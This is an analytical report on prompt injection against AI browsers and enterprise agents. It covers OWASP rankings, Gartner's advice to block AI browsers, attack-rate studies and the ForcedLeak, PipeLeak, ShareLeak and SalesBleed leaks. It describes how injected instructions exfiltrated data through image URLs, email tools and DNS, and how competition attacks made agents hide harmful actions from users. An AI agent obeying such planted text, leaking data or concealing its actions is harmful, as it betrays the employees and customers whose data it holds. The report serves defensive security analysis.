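# Should companies block AI browsers and agents? The views of security analysts and security chiefs

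## Prompt injection and its place on the OWASP lists

In December 2025 the research firm Gartner told companies to block AI browsers for now, because these browsers can leak data and follow instructions hidden in web pages. Security chiefs are divided on this, and many would rather allow the software and limit what it can access.

An AI browser is a web browser with a built-in AI assistant that can read pages and act on them for the user, such as by filling in a form. It is a type of AI agent, a language model that can act through tools such as an email account, a company database or the buttons on a page. The decision to allow such software usually involves the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for an organisation's security. Much of the argument concerns exfiltration, moving data out of an organisation to someone who should not have it. Prompt injection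 is one way to make an agent exfiltrate data, and nobody has yet found a complete fix for it.

### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is input that makes a language model behave in ways its developer did not intend. In direct injection, the user types the input. For example, a visitor to a shop's website might tell the support chatbot to forget its previous instructions and look up other customers' orders. In indirect injection, the input is in material the model reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a form entry, and the user may never see it. Hidden text works as well as visible text if the model processes it, according to *LLM01*, the 2023 entry on prompt injection in OWASP's list of security risks.

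That entry describes several attacks. In one, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and text on the page instructs the model to include an image in its answer and write a summary of the conversation into the image's web address. The user's browser requests that address to load the image, which sends the conversation summary to the attacker's server without the user clicking on anything. In another, the page tells the model to delete the user's emails, and a plugin with access to the mailbox deletes them. In a third, a job applicant's résumé contains an instruction to praise the candidate, so the recruiter's summarising tool reports an excellent match.

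The indirect form is harder for a company to police because the attacker needs no account on its systems. The attacker only has to leave text where an employee's agent will read it, and the agent then works with the employee's logins. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT services firm, reproduces an example that OWASP added to its latest edition, in which "text planted in a low-privilege but trusted channel", such as a support ticket or feedback form, leads the agent to copy out code or databases that the attacker could not have opened directly. The software vendor Respan points out that if an agent keeps a memory between sessions, a single injection can survive there and affect later work.

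### Why a complete fix is hard to find

A typical application gives the model the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and any documents or pages the request calls for, in that order. The application joins these into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and the model predicts what comes next. Eric (2026) notes in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a Taiwanese practitioner's guide, that nothing in the sequence gives the developer's words a different type from anyone else's. OWASP concluded in 2023 that there is no fool-proof prevention inside the model because models "do not segregate instructions and external data from each other".

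Developers can label outside material, which OWASP recommended as a way to reduce its influence, but the labels are part of the same stream of text. Training a model to give labelled passages less authority helps, but no separate mechanism stops it from acting on a persuasive sentence in the wrong passage. Developers also cannot simply remove everything that looks like an instruction, since an assistant that reads "please move the meeting to Thursday" in an email is useful because it can act on that sentence. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains that responding to instructions in ordinary language is the core feature of these systems, and that malicious instructions are difficult to identify reliably.

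Security specialists often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. A careless website might build its query by pasting a visitor's entry into a command, so that typing Smith produces "find the records where the name is 'Smith'". An attacker types a quotation mark followed by "or 1=1". The quotation mark closes the name early, the database treats the rest as part of the command, and since 1 always equals 1, it can return every record in the table. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the database a command with an empty slot and, separately, the visitor's entry as the value for that slot. The database interprets the command before it fills the slot, so nothing in the entry can change the command.

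Language models have no such slot. Jason Soroko of Sectigo, which sells digital certificates, told the security vendor ReversingLabs that every mitigation for prompt injection therefore lowers the probability that an attack succeeds but does not reduce it to zero.

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre warned in a December 2025 blog post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. It considers a language model an inherently "confusable" deputy. In security jargon, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Since full mitigation may be impossible, the centre advised organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks.

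Later that month, OpenAI wrote about its own AI browser, ChatGPT Atlas. It compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and said the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The admission carries some weight because OpenAI had a commercial reason to say the opposite, but the comparison with fraud also makes the remaining risk sound like an ordinary part of being online. OpenAI still expected to make attacks harder, and said it had trained a language model to act as an automated attacker and find new injections before outsiders did. By March 2026, it was arguing that developers cannot rely on filtering inputs alone and should design agents to limit the harm from successful manipulation.

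Specialists at OWASP took a similar view that summer. Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a London security conference in June. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, told ReversingLabs that prompt injection had once seemed comparable to SQL injection, because sufficient care would largely prevent both, but that this assumption had proved false. Wilson also thinks attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. Even if he is right, the success rate of any particular attack could still be falling. There is wide support only for the narrower claim that no known method brings the rate to zero.

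### How OWASP ranks the risk

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of software weaknesses. Developers and security teams use the lists to decide what to work on first. OWASP's GenAI Security Project has published three editions of a Top 10 for large language model (LLM) applications, in which the top entry is labelled LLM01. Hundreds of practitioners contribute, and until 2026 they ranked the entries by judgement alone.

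Security companies also support the work. When OWASP (2026) publicised the newest edition in September, it welcomed four new sponsors, among them WitnessAI and Evoke Security, which sell protection for AI systems. Palo Alto Networks, a large security vendor, described itself as a contributor to the list. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, another security company. Some of the people who rank these risks therefore earn their living by protecting against them, though none of this shows that anyone slanted a vote.

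Prompt injection has ranked first on every list, while its definition has widened. OWASP (2023) said the vulnerability occurs "when an attacker manipulates a large language model (LLM) through crafted inputs" and the model unknowingly carries out the attacker's intentions. In the 2025 edition, dated November 2024, OWASP dropped the attacker from the definition. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* covers user prompts that alter a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, including by accident. In one of its scenarios, a company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to catch AI-written applications, and an applicant unknowingly triggers it by using a language model to polish a résumé.

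The 2025 entry also stopped treating "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection and reserved the word for inputs that make a model disregard its safety rules entirely. OWASP had previously stated that no fool-proof prevention exists within the model, but in 2025 it said it was unclear whether any fool-proof method exists.

The 2026 definition is still broad, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. It covers input from a legitimate user or a malicious actor that changes the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. Other things being equal, a category that includes accidents as well as attacks should contain more incidents than one limited to attacks, which makes the figures that came with the 2026 edition more surprising.

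| Rank | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| 2 | Insecure output handling | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure |
| 3 | Training data poisoning | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
| 4 | Model denial of service | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain |
| 5 | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |
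| 6 | Sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
| 7 | Insecure plugin design | System prompt leakage | Misinformation |
| 8 | Excessive agency | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure |
| 9 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
| 10 | Model theft | Unbounded consumption | Improper output handling |

### The 2026 edition and its incident data

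For the August 2026 edition, the project checked its vote against data on past incidents. According to ReversingLabs, the team collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI-related harms. It then built classifiers to sort the records into categories, and 6,639 records (86%) contained enough detail to be sorted. Wilson said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to factor into the decision.

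The vote still counted for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one-quarter. The project leaders reasoned that a single noisy year of data should not overturn the judgement of practitioners, but should be able to move an entry where the two were far apart. The gap was largest for misinformation, meaning false or unsupported output that a person or another program then relies on. Voters had ranked it near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident data. It finished seventh, up from ninth.

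Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a blog post from a seller of application security tools, takes this count of incidents to mean that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. The claim about expense goes too far, because the count measures only how often failures happen, and one stolen customer database may cost more than many wrong answers.

The vote and the data agreed much more closely on excessive agency, OWASP's name for giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. It ranked eighth in 2023 and later sixth, and has now risen to third. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, which sells password and access management, told ReversingLabs that most early applications were simple chat windows or single-step tools, but that by 2026 agents with memory, file access and the ability to carry out multistep tasks were the norm. A manipulated agent can delete files,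 not just produce an embarrassing reply as a chatbot would. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the ranking, arguing that an AI system needs a good deal of agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it may leave an organisation less secure.

Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but on the incident record alone it would have fallen out of the top ten, the reverse of the pattern for misinformation.

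Prompt injection's first place depends heavily on the vote. If the project had simply averaged ranks using its two weights, prompt injection, first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incident data, would have scored at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). An entry ranked second on both measures would have scored 2 and taken first place. Sensitive information disclosure may well have been such an entry, since it finished second and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from another security vendor, describes it as the one risk on which vote and data fully agree. So either prompt injection led the vote by a wide margin, which averaging ranks would hide, or the project's leaders used some discretion. In both cases, its first place reflects what practitioners believe about the danger, while the incident data alone would have placed it lower.

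### Does good defence explain the low count?

OWASP offers an explanation for the mismatch, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". By this explanation, the public count understates a risk that mature teams spend substantial money to contain. Invicti reports that the project calls this a "defense effect".

It could be true. A city may have few large fires because it has good fire regulations, even though fire is dangerous. But it may also have few because it is built of stone, and the number of fires alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

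The 2026 material also gives reasons to doubt that defences fully explain the low count of prompt injection incidents. The project's leaders assume throughout that attackers will fool the model, and Wilson believes the attackers are pulling ahead. Invicti reads the low count as a sign that defences are working, but in the same passage calls instructions hidden in images, audio or video a "mostly undefended" route. These statements could all be true if attackers regularly fool models but controls around the model, such as narrow permissions, prevent any harm worth recording. Yet narrow permissions are also the remedy for excessive agency, which has enough incidents to support a place near the top. Controls strong enough to keep the prompt injection count low should have lowered the excessive agency count too.

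Companies' own logs would provide better evidence for the defence effect. If OWASP is right, the logs should show many injection attempts stopped by controls, and successful attacks should cluster in organisations with weak controls. Hired attackers could also test comparable agents with and without the usual defences to measure how much the defences contribute.

A different explanation is how the project sorted its records. OWASP's diagram, as Eric describes it, groups the ten risks by their role in an attack, as ways in, amplifiers of the damage or final harms. Excessive agency is usually an amplifier. A single attack can begin with an injection, spread because the agent has too many permissions, and end with the disclosure of customer data. ForcedLeak, the 2025 demonstration in which text in a web form led a Salesforce agent to give up customer records, would fit under injection, excessive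 agency or disclosure. If the classifiers gave each incident one label based on the visible damage, they counted many injections as disclosure or excessive agency.

This explanation fits the data better than the defence effect does, since it accounts for both the low count in one category and the high counts in the two categories where injections tend to end up. It is also the easiest to check. The project could take a random sample of the 6,639 records, have people label every identifiable cause in each, and see how often an injection came first. Many records may lack the detail to show a first cause, and their share would be worth publishing too.

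Under-reporting probably plays some part. OWASP's 2023 entry warned that a compromised model can serve an attacker without setting off the usual safeguards or alerting the user. Because the agent acts under a real employee's login, a theft may look like ordinary work in the logs. Vulnerability databases also leave gaps, because they mainly record flaws in products, many of which researchers find before any criminal does, and because the operator of a cloud service can often repair a flaw on its own servers without publishing an entry. To measure under-reporting, investigators could review past agent logs at a sample of companies, or plant decoy records that raise an alarm when anyone uses them. If known cases then rose sharply while the number of attempts stayed the same, that would point to under-reporting.

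The count may also be low because few criminals have tried. Phishing and stolen passwords still work, and agents with broad permissions have only recently become common. Researchers could test this by running decoy agents with no special protection, letting them read public web pages and incoming email, and counting the hostile instructions they meet. If the decoys met few, good defence could not be the reason. For a company deciding about AI browsers, a lack of attempts would be the least reassuring explanation, because attackers' habits can change much faster than the way a language model processes its input.

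## Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

Gartner sells research and advice to executives, including chief information security officers (CISOs). On 1 December 2025 it published *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, by the analysts Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts. Only clients can read the full report, so public discussion relies on Gartner's summary, quotations in the press and Xu's Computer Weekly article, *Why organisations must block AI browsers*. TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now* quotes the report's central instruction: "CISOs must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future".

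### Which browsers the advice covers

Gartner defines an AI browser by two features, according to the technology site Thurrott's article *Gartner*. The browser must have both a sidebar where the user can ask an assistant about the page on screen and the ability to complete tasks on websites by itself, including sites that require a login.

Gartner's examples, Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, meet both parts of its definition. Thurrott argued in December 2025 that Microsoft Edge, which comes with Windows, already did as well, and that Google was racing to add agentic features to Chrome, the most popular browser. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on securing these browsers, cites Google's May 2026 announcement that it was bringing its Gemini assistant in Chrome to Android. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from August 2026, is about an extension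 that gives Chrome an agent, which a company would miss if it banned only Comet and Atlas by name.

In practice, the advice to block "all AI browsers" covers any browser assistant whose back end the company has not approved. Xu does not take the phrase literally, since it would then soon include the browsers most employees already use. The Computer Weekly article recommends experimenting only with tools the organisation already trusts, and says that if Edge gains more agentic functions, it will be an attractive option for companies that keep sensitive data in Microsoft 365. A company could keep Edge or Chrome and still follow the advice by switching off the assistant, provided the vendor lets administrators do that.

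### The argument and an example

Gartner's reasoning, as far as it is public, comes down to five premises:

1. The browser sends open tabs and browsing history to an AI back end.
2. A web page can mislead the agent, which can also make mistakes of its own or give an employee's credentials to a phishing site.
3. The default settings favour convenience over security.
4. The risks will take "years, not months" to understand, and nobody can remove them all.
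5. For most organisations, the risk therefore outweighs the benefit.

Suppose an employee has the payroll system and a work mailbox open in two tabs, and asks the browser to summarise a supplier's page in a third. The browser may send the payroll tab to the back end along with the supplier's page, so salary data leaves the company even without an attack (premise 1). Under the default settings, the provider may then store that data for a long time (premise 3).

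Someone who broke into the supplier's website may also have hidden instructions on the page for the agent to copy the latest invoice from the mailbox into a contact form. The agent can do so because the mailbox is already open under the employee's login. It might instead follow a link to a fake payroll login page and enter a password there. Even without an attacker, it might misread the price list and report a discount that doesn't exist. These are all cases of premise 2.

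The security team could block that contact form the next day, but another page could contain the same instruction in different words, and the team has no complete list of the ways this can go wrong (premise 4). The benefit is that the employee has saved a few minutes of reading (premise 5).

### Objections to the premises

Most companies already keep sensitive data in someone else's cloud, so sending data to a back end is not by itself a leak. Gartner partly concedes this. Briefly's *Block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future* quotes its report as saying that exposure increases "unless security and privacy settings are deliberately hardened and centrally managed". But a company that buys cloud storage decides what to put there, whereas an AI browser sends whatever is open. Alex Lisle of Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, told TechNewsWorld that an ordinary browser keeps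 each tab separate while an AI browser reads them all. Chris Anderson of ByteNova added that leaked records often cannot be "reset" as a password can. ByteNova develops AI that runs on local devices, so it gains when customers distrust cloud back ends, but the point about records is sound.

Safety measures can increase the data that leaves a company. Anthropic says that an automated check on Claude's actions in the browser can access the latest screenshot, and that Anthropic can keep a copy. In the payroll example, a check meant to stop a hostile page could lead Anthropic to store a screenshot of the salaries.

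Like AI agents, people fall for phishing and book the wrong flights. The fair test is whether an employee causes more harm with an agent than without one, and Gartner has not published such a comparison. There are still reasons to expect agents to fail differently from people. Randolph Barr, CISO of Cequence Security, which sells protection against bots, told TechNewsWorld that a website can recognise an AI browser with a few lines of JavaScript. An attacker could therefore show hostile text only to agents, and the same text may work on thousands of them. Agents also still make ordinary mistakes. *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* (Hale, 2026) reported in September that they were still not great at browsing on their own.

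One risk Gartner warns of is that employees may tell the browser to complete their mandatory security training for them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. This risk comes from employees' behavior and exists even when the agent works as designed.

Default settings are the weakest reason for a ban, because a company can change them. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, which sells security training, pointed out in the same article that many technologies put convenience first. But the changes are hard to enforce. Xu's article tells pilot users to adjust the settings themselves "until centralised management becomes available", and a security team with ten thousand laptops cannot rely on users to do that. Once a vendor supplies central controls, the objection to default settings no longer applies to its browser.

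Some critics of the fourth premise argue that no software is free of risk, and that a company waiting for certainty would never have adopted email. But Gartner says that organisations with little tolerance for risk may need to block for longer, which implies that others could stop earlier with some risk remaining. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, gives a better reason for caution by distinguishing bugs, which vendors fix, from the authority an agent has while it works, which no patch removes. The critical flaw that researchers found in Atlas days after its launch, which Xu cites, was a bug, but an agent with access to both payroll and a hostile web page would be dangerous even in a browser with no bugs.

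The last premise has the least support. APH Networks' *Security Experts Warn Companies to 'Block All AI Browsers Now'* quotes Gartner calling AI browsers "too risky for general adoption by most organizations", but the public material doesn't measure the benefit. Xu mentions summaries, drafted emails and automated purchases without saying how much time they save. The article also doesn't estimate how often a leak would happen or what it would cost. Briefly's *Keep AI browsers out of your enterprise, warns Gartner* reports that 27.7% of organisations have at least one Atlas user. That shows some demand, though one user is enough for a company of any size to be counted.

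Gartner's defenders can answer that companies lose little by waiting when the benefit is a few minutes a day and a leak is permanent. Waiting was a reasonable choice in December 2025, but the case for it weakens as agents become more useful. It may never have suited a firm whose staff spend their days comparing public web pages with nothing confidential open. A company could test whether an agent is worth using with a small trial that times routine web tasks with and without it and logs every error.

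### Exceptions, and whether anyone can use them

The advice lets a company allow limited use of a particular browser if it reviews the browser's back end and finds the security acceptable. Xu would restrict pilots to employees who understand AI well, and to low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data or critical applications. Those employees should keep confidential material out of their open tabs, watch the agent as it works and stop it if it behaves oddly. The company should turn off data retention and decide deliberately whether to let the browser connect to company email.

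Several people whom TechNewsWorld interviewed doubt that the review is possible. Will Tran of Spin.AI, which sells security for cloud software, said vendors will not let customers audit a model's internal workings, training data or prompt processing. Akhil Verghese of Krazimo, an AI consultancy, said vendors also don't disclose what the browsers do with data before it reaches the model, and that the terms of service may change. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, gives this some support. It rated Comet's autonomy the highest of any agent it covered, and found no safety evaluations specific to Comet and no third-party testing.

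If Tran and Verghese are right that nobody can assess the back end, no AI browser can qualify for the exception, and the ban becomes stricter. It would cover even Edge, contrary to Xu's own suggestion. But they demand more than companies do of other cloud services. Without knowing the model's internals, a customer can establish by contract how long the provider keeps data, who may see it and whether it trains models on it. Those terms address most of the first premise.

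Outsiders can test whether hostile pages fool an agent by showing it such pages and counting how often it follows their instructions. A contract does not provide this evidence, and trusting Microsoft to handle documents does not show how an agent in Edge would respond to hidden text. The objection therefore strengthens the case for blocking browsers whose makers disclose little and permit no testing, but the exception could still apply to other browsers.

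Companies may find the conditions on users harder to meet than the review. Chris Hutchins, a healthcare consultant, told TechNewsWorld that employees may not change their habits if they see no harm in the data they work with. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, which sells browser security, wanted technical limits on which sites an AI browser can reach, even when a company trusts the browser's vendor.

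### Attack rates after a year of testing

Gartner expected understanding to take years. A year later, researchers and developers have published many measurements of how often prompt injection succeeds against agents that use browsers or other graphical interfaces.

The success rate of attacks in Anthropic's own tests fell steeply. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reported that in the first tests of the company's Chrome extension, in August 2025, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time, and 11.2% with safeguards. That November, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 against a program that combined attack techniques known to work and had 100 attempts. The program succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% with safeguards. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting that no attack in the evaluation it first developed for the pilot succeeded against three newer models, even without the extra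 safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a success rate of zero for one of them, Opus 5, across 129 browser scenarios. The decline is real but hard to measure exactly, because Anthropic changed its grading method and model settings over this period.

An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 documentation, reported that a single attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

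People outside the labs have also attacked these systems. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that the security firm Gray Swan held with AI companies and British and American government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant text that would make an agent do something harmful. In nearly every scenario, the text also had to make the agent hide the action from the user. Participants succeeded against all 13 models. Where agents worked through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, 3.13% of attempts succeeded.

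This rate could overstate or understate the risk. Contestants saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real attacker seldom would. But most attempts were failed drafts. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of the successful attacks, and for models in the Claude and GPT families, which were among the hardest to break, at least half worked again on the same model. A low average rate therefore reflects how long an attacker must search for wording that works, much more than how dangerous that wording is once it is on a web page.

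Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BrowseSafe++* in October. The team, which includes Perplexity employees, built 32,187 test cases from injections found on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. People are therefore already planting such text, so a lack of attempts cannot fully explain the low count in OWASP's incident data. The researchers then gave seven agents 1,024 tasks each in a sandbox. If the original injection failed, a language model rewrote it based on the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts in all. A real attacker could practise in much the same way on a personal copy of the browser.

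| Test | Agent | Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Opus 4.5 with safeguards | Program with 100 attempts | 1.4% |
| VentureBeat, on February 2026 figures | Opus 4.6 with safeguards | 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Dziemian and colleagues, March 2026 | Computer-use agents, average | People, each attempt counted | 3.13% |
| The Decoder, on Anthropic's figures | Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
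| Chen and colleagues, October 2026 | Sonnet 5 | Original text, then up to 64 attempts | 2.05%, then 30.66% |
| Chen and colleagues, October 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Original text, then up to 64 attempts | 0.49%, then 65.23% |
| Chen and colleagues, October 2026 | Five other models | Original text, then up to 64 attempts | 0.59–4.00%, then 78.81–95.41% |

Sonnet 5 was one of the three models that no attack fooled in Anthropic's evaluation, yet the adaptive attacker beat it on nearly a third of tasks. The two tests ran the model inside different software, which may account for part of the gap. The attacks also differed, because Anthropic's evaluation dated from the 2025 pilot, while Chen's attacker wrote new text against the specific model it was attacking.

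The attack's success also depended on the attacker's goal. Sonnet 5 gave a manipulated answer in 40.57% of the tasks where that was the goal, but took an action that changed something, such as a file or message, in only 7.90% of the tasks that called for one. The lower figure is probably more relevant to a company worried about an agent sending out its data, although a false summary of a supplier's terms can also be costly. The adaptive test left out the strongest models used elsewhere in the study, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which may resist attacks better.

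Newer models are not always safer. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of agents in general, found that attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and the smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. Safety also varies among AI browsers. Researchers tricked four of the seven popular browsers they tested into handing over personal data, according to Priyadarshini (2026) in *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers*.

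Gartner was right that the risk would not disappear, but "years, not months" now looks too pessimistic as an estimate of how long it would take to understand it. Within a year, researchers had workable tests, a large collection of real attacks and a fair idea of why results differ. They do not yet have a figure CISOs could use to predict losses, because none of these tests measures how often an employee's browser will encounter a skilled attacker.

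### What Gartner has said since

Gartner does not appear to have publicly revised or withdrawn the advice. Xu's article, written ahead of a Gartner conference in March 2026, repeats it. Mirolyubov and Watts later co-wrote a February 2026 guide to secure enterprise browsers, a separate class of product, which Palo Alto Networks promotes to its customers. In November, Gartner analysts urged chief information officers to slow down on AI, as Martins (2026) reported in *Gartner says CIOs must apply the brakes on AI*, but they were talking about AI in general.

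Xu advises companies to keep the block until the tools mature and "robust safeguards are proven". Gartner has not publicly named a test or attack rate that would count as proof, so each company has to choose its own.

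## ForcedLeak and later leaks from enterprise agents

Many companies also run agents inside the software that holds their customer records, and researchers have repeatedly made those agents leak data. Salesforce, a large seller of such software, offers a platform, Agentforce, for building sales, marketing and commerce agents. The agents work with a customer relationship management (CRM) database, which stores a company's contacts, deals and correspondence.

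Strangers can add text to that database. A Salesforce feature called Web-to-Lead creates a public form for possible customers, or "leads", such as conference attendees, and saves their answers in the CRM. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* reported in 2025 that Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, had found a flaw, which it named ForcedLeak, that let attackers steal customer data through this form.

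### How ForcedLeak worked

The attacker fills in the form as an ordinary lead and writes instructions for the agent in the description field. Noma Security's *ForcedLeak* (2025) explains that the attacker uses this field because it holds 42,000 characters, while the name, company and email fields hold 40 to 80. The check on what visitors type was the first safeguard to fail, so Salesforce stored the instructions as if they were a customer's enquiry.

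The attacker's instructions take effect only when an employee asks the agent about that lead. Noma tested this with an ordinary request to look up the person, answer their questions and draft a reply. The agent read the description and carried out the attacker's instructions along with the employee's, because nothing reliably separated the lead's text from the employee's request.

The agent then collected the email addresses of the other leads, although the request was about only one. If it had been able to read only that lead's record, the attacker would have got back little more than the form entry. An earlier test suggested that Agentforce's limits on subject matter were also loose, since it answered "orange" when Noma asked what colour red and yellow make.

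Finally, the email addresses went to Noma's server inside an image's web address, as in OWASP's 2023 example. Salesforce guarded against this with a content security policy, which tells a browser which domains it may load images from. But the policy still listed a domain whose registration had lapsed, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *ForcedLeak*, and Noma bought that domain for $5.

The lapsed domain may not have been the only way to get data out, although Noma considered it essential to the attack. The policy Noma published also approved every address under Amazon's cloud domain, where anyone can rent space.

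### Salesforce's response and the question of losses

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. On 8 September, Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents. Noma published its findings on 25 September, listing a CVSS score of 9.4 out of 10 for the flaw.

Salesforce also took back the lapsed domain. It told SecurityWeek that prompt injection "remains a complex and evolving area" and that it continued to invest in security controls.

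Under the new rule, Salesforce blocks any outside address that an agent generates or calls unless the customer's administrator has approved it. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that administrators can approve a whole family of addresses with a wildcard, and that an approval applies across the company's Salesforce system, not just to its agents. A hurried administrator could therefore approve far more than an agent needs.

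Noma ran the attack on a system it had set up for the purpose and described the damage that could follow "if exploited". This showed that the theft was possible, but Noma did not report that any customer had lost data. The CVSS score is not evidence of a real attack either, because it rates how severe a flaw is and can be very high for one that no criminal has ever used.

Noma advised customers to search their existing leads for suspicious entries, so it had not ruled out earlier use. Earlier use of this exact route is less likely, because the domain was for sale when Noma looked. A previous thief would have had to buy it and then give it up.

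Meanwhile, criminals were stealing data from Salesforce customers in other ways. TechNadu mentions an FBI alert that September about two groups whose breaches affected several companies. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* from August warn about phishing and a security incident involving Drift, an outside app that customers had connected to Salesforce. Unlike ForcedLeak, which was a warning about possible future attacks, those notices describe real incidents and a threat to customers at the time.

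### PipeLeak and ShareLeak

In April 2026 Capsule Security, another company that sells protection for AI agents, disclosed two more leaks. Both begin with a form that anyone can fill in.

PipeLeak affected Agentforce and again used a lead form. When an employee asks the agent to review the lead, the agent follows the instructions in it. By then Salesforce was blocking unapproved web addresses, but VentureBeat reported that Capsule got the data out through the agent's own email tool. When the article was published, Salesforce had not issued a public advisory or a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a flaw.

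Salesforce told VentureBeat that it had "remediated the specific scenario described", according to the website Claw Times. It also changed the default so that a person must approve an email before an agent sends it.

This extended a measure from August 2025, when Salesforce began requiring confirmation before agents changed contact details, cancelled orders or reset passwords. Salesforce said then that it was applying the measure to all of Agentforce's standard actions, but email evidently still lacked it by default eight months later.

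Requiring confirmation should stop an agent from emailing a customer list to an unknown address. It is weaker in the situation Noma tested, where the employee has asked the agent to reply to a lead. The lead is the attacker, so the recipient's address looks right, and only an employee who reads the whole message will notice other customers' details in it. Salesforce warned in 2025 that its service agents would ask for confirmation more often, and people who approve dozens of routine messages a day may stop reading them closely.

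ShareLeak affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. The attacker puts instructions in a comment field on a public form made with SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, and the agent reads them when it processes the entry. Capsule reported the flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. The flaw, CVE-2026-21520, has a CVSS severity score of 7.5. According to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), the score reflects that the attacker needs no account and no action by a victim, and can read confidential data but not alter it.

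Microsoft also lists the flaw as "Not Exploited". The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation either, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026). These entries mean that neither body knew of an attack when it made its assessment. Nobody has publicly said even this much about ForcedLeak.

Accounts differ on whether Microsoft's patch worked. Claw Times wrote that it "did not fully prevent data exfiltration", citing Capsule's tests, in which data leaked even when Microsoft's safety mechanisms had flagged the behaviour as suspicious. But CSO Online appears to place the tests before the patch, saying that Microsoft fixed the issue after Capsule disclosed it. If that order is right, the tests show that a filter failed but don't show whether the patch worked. Capsule could settle the matter by submitting the same form entry to the patched service and publishing the dated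 result.

### Patching one route at a time

A third leak from Agentforce followed in September 2026. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes SalesBleed, which the security company Zenity found. The instructions again arrived through Web-to-Lead, and the agent looked up company names and deal sizes. This time the data left through the domain name system (DNS), which translates internet names into numerical addresses.

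DNS can carry data because a computer has to look up a domain name before it can connect to that domain. If the name begins with a stolen company name and ends with the attacker's domain, the lookup delivers the stolen part to the attacker's DNS server, even if the computer never loads a page or an image. Zenity's version got past the trusted-address control that Salesforce had introduced after ForcedLeak.

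| Leak from Agentforce | Published | Way in | Way out | Salesforce's repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | September 2025 | Web-to-Lead form | Image request to a lapsed domain | Recovered the domain and enforced trusted addresses |
| PipeLeak | April 2026 | Public lead form | Agent's email tool | Required human confirmation for email by default |
| SalesBleed | September 2026 | Web-to-Lead form | DNS lookup | Closed the gap in the trusted-address control |

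Salesforce's main fixes blocked the route by which data left the system. Researchers then got in the same way as before and found another route for taking data out. Microsoft's products have a similar history. In 2025, Zenity built a copy of a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and showed that an email could make the copy reply with customer data. Microsoft fixed that leak months before Capsule found ShareLeak.

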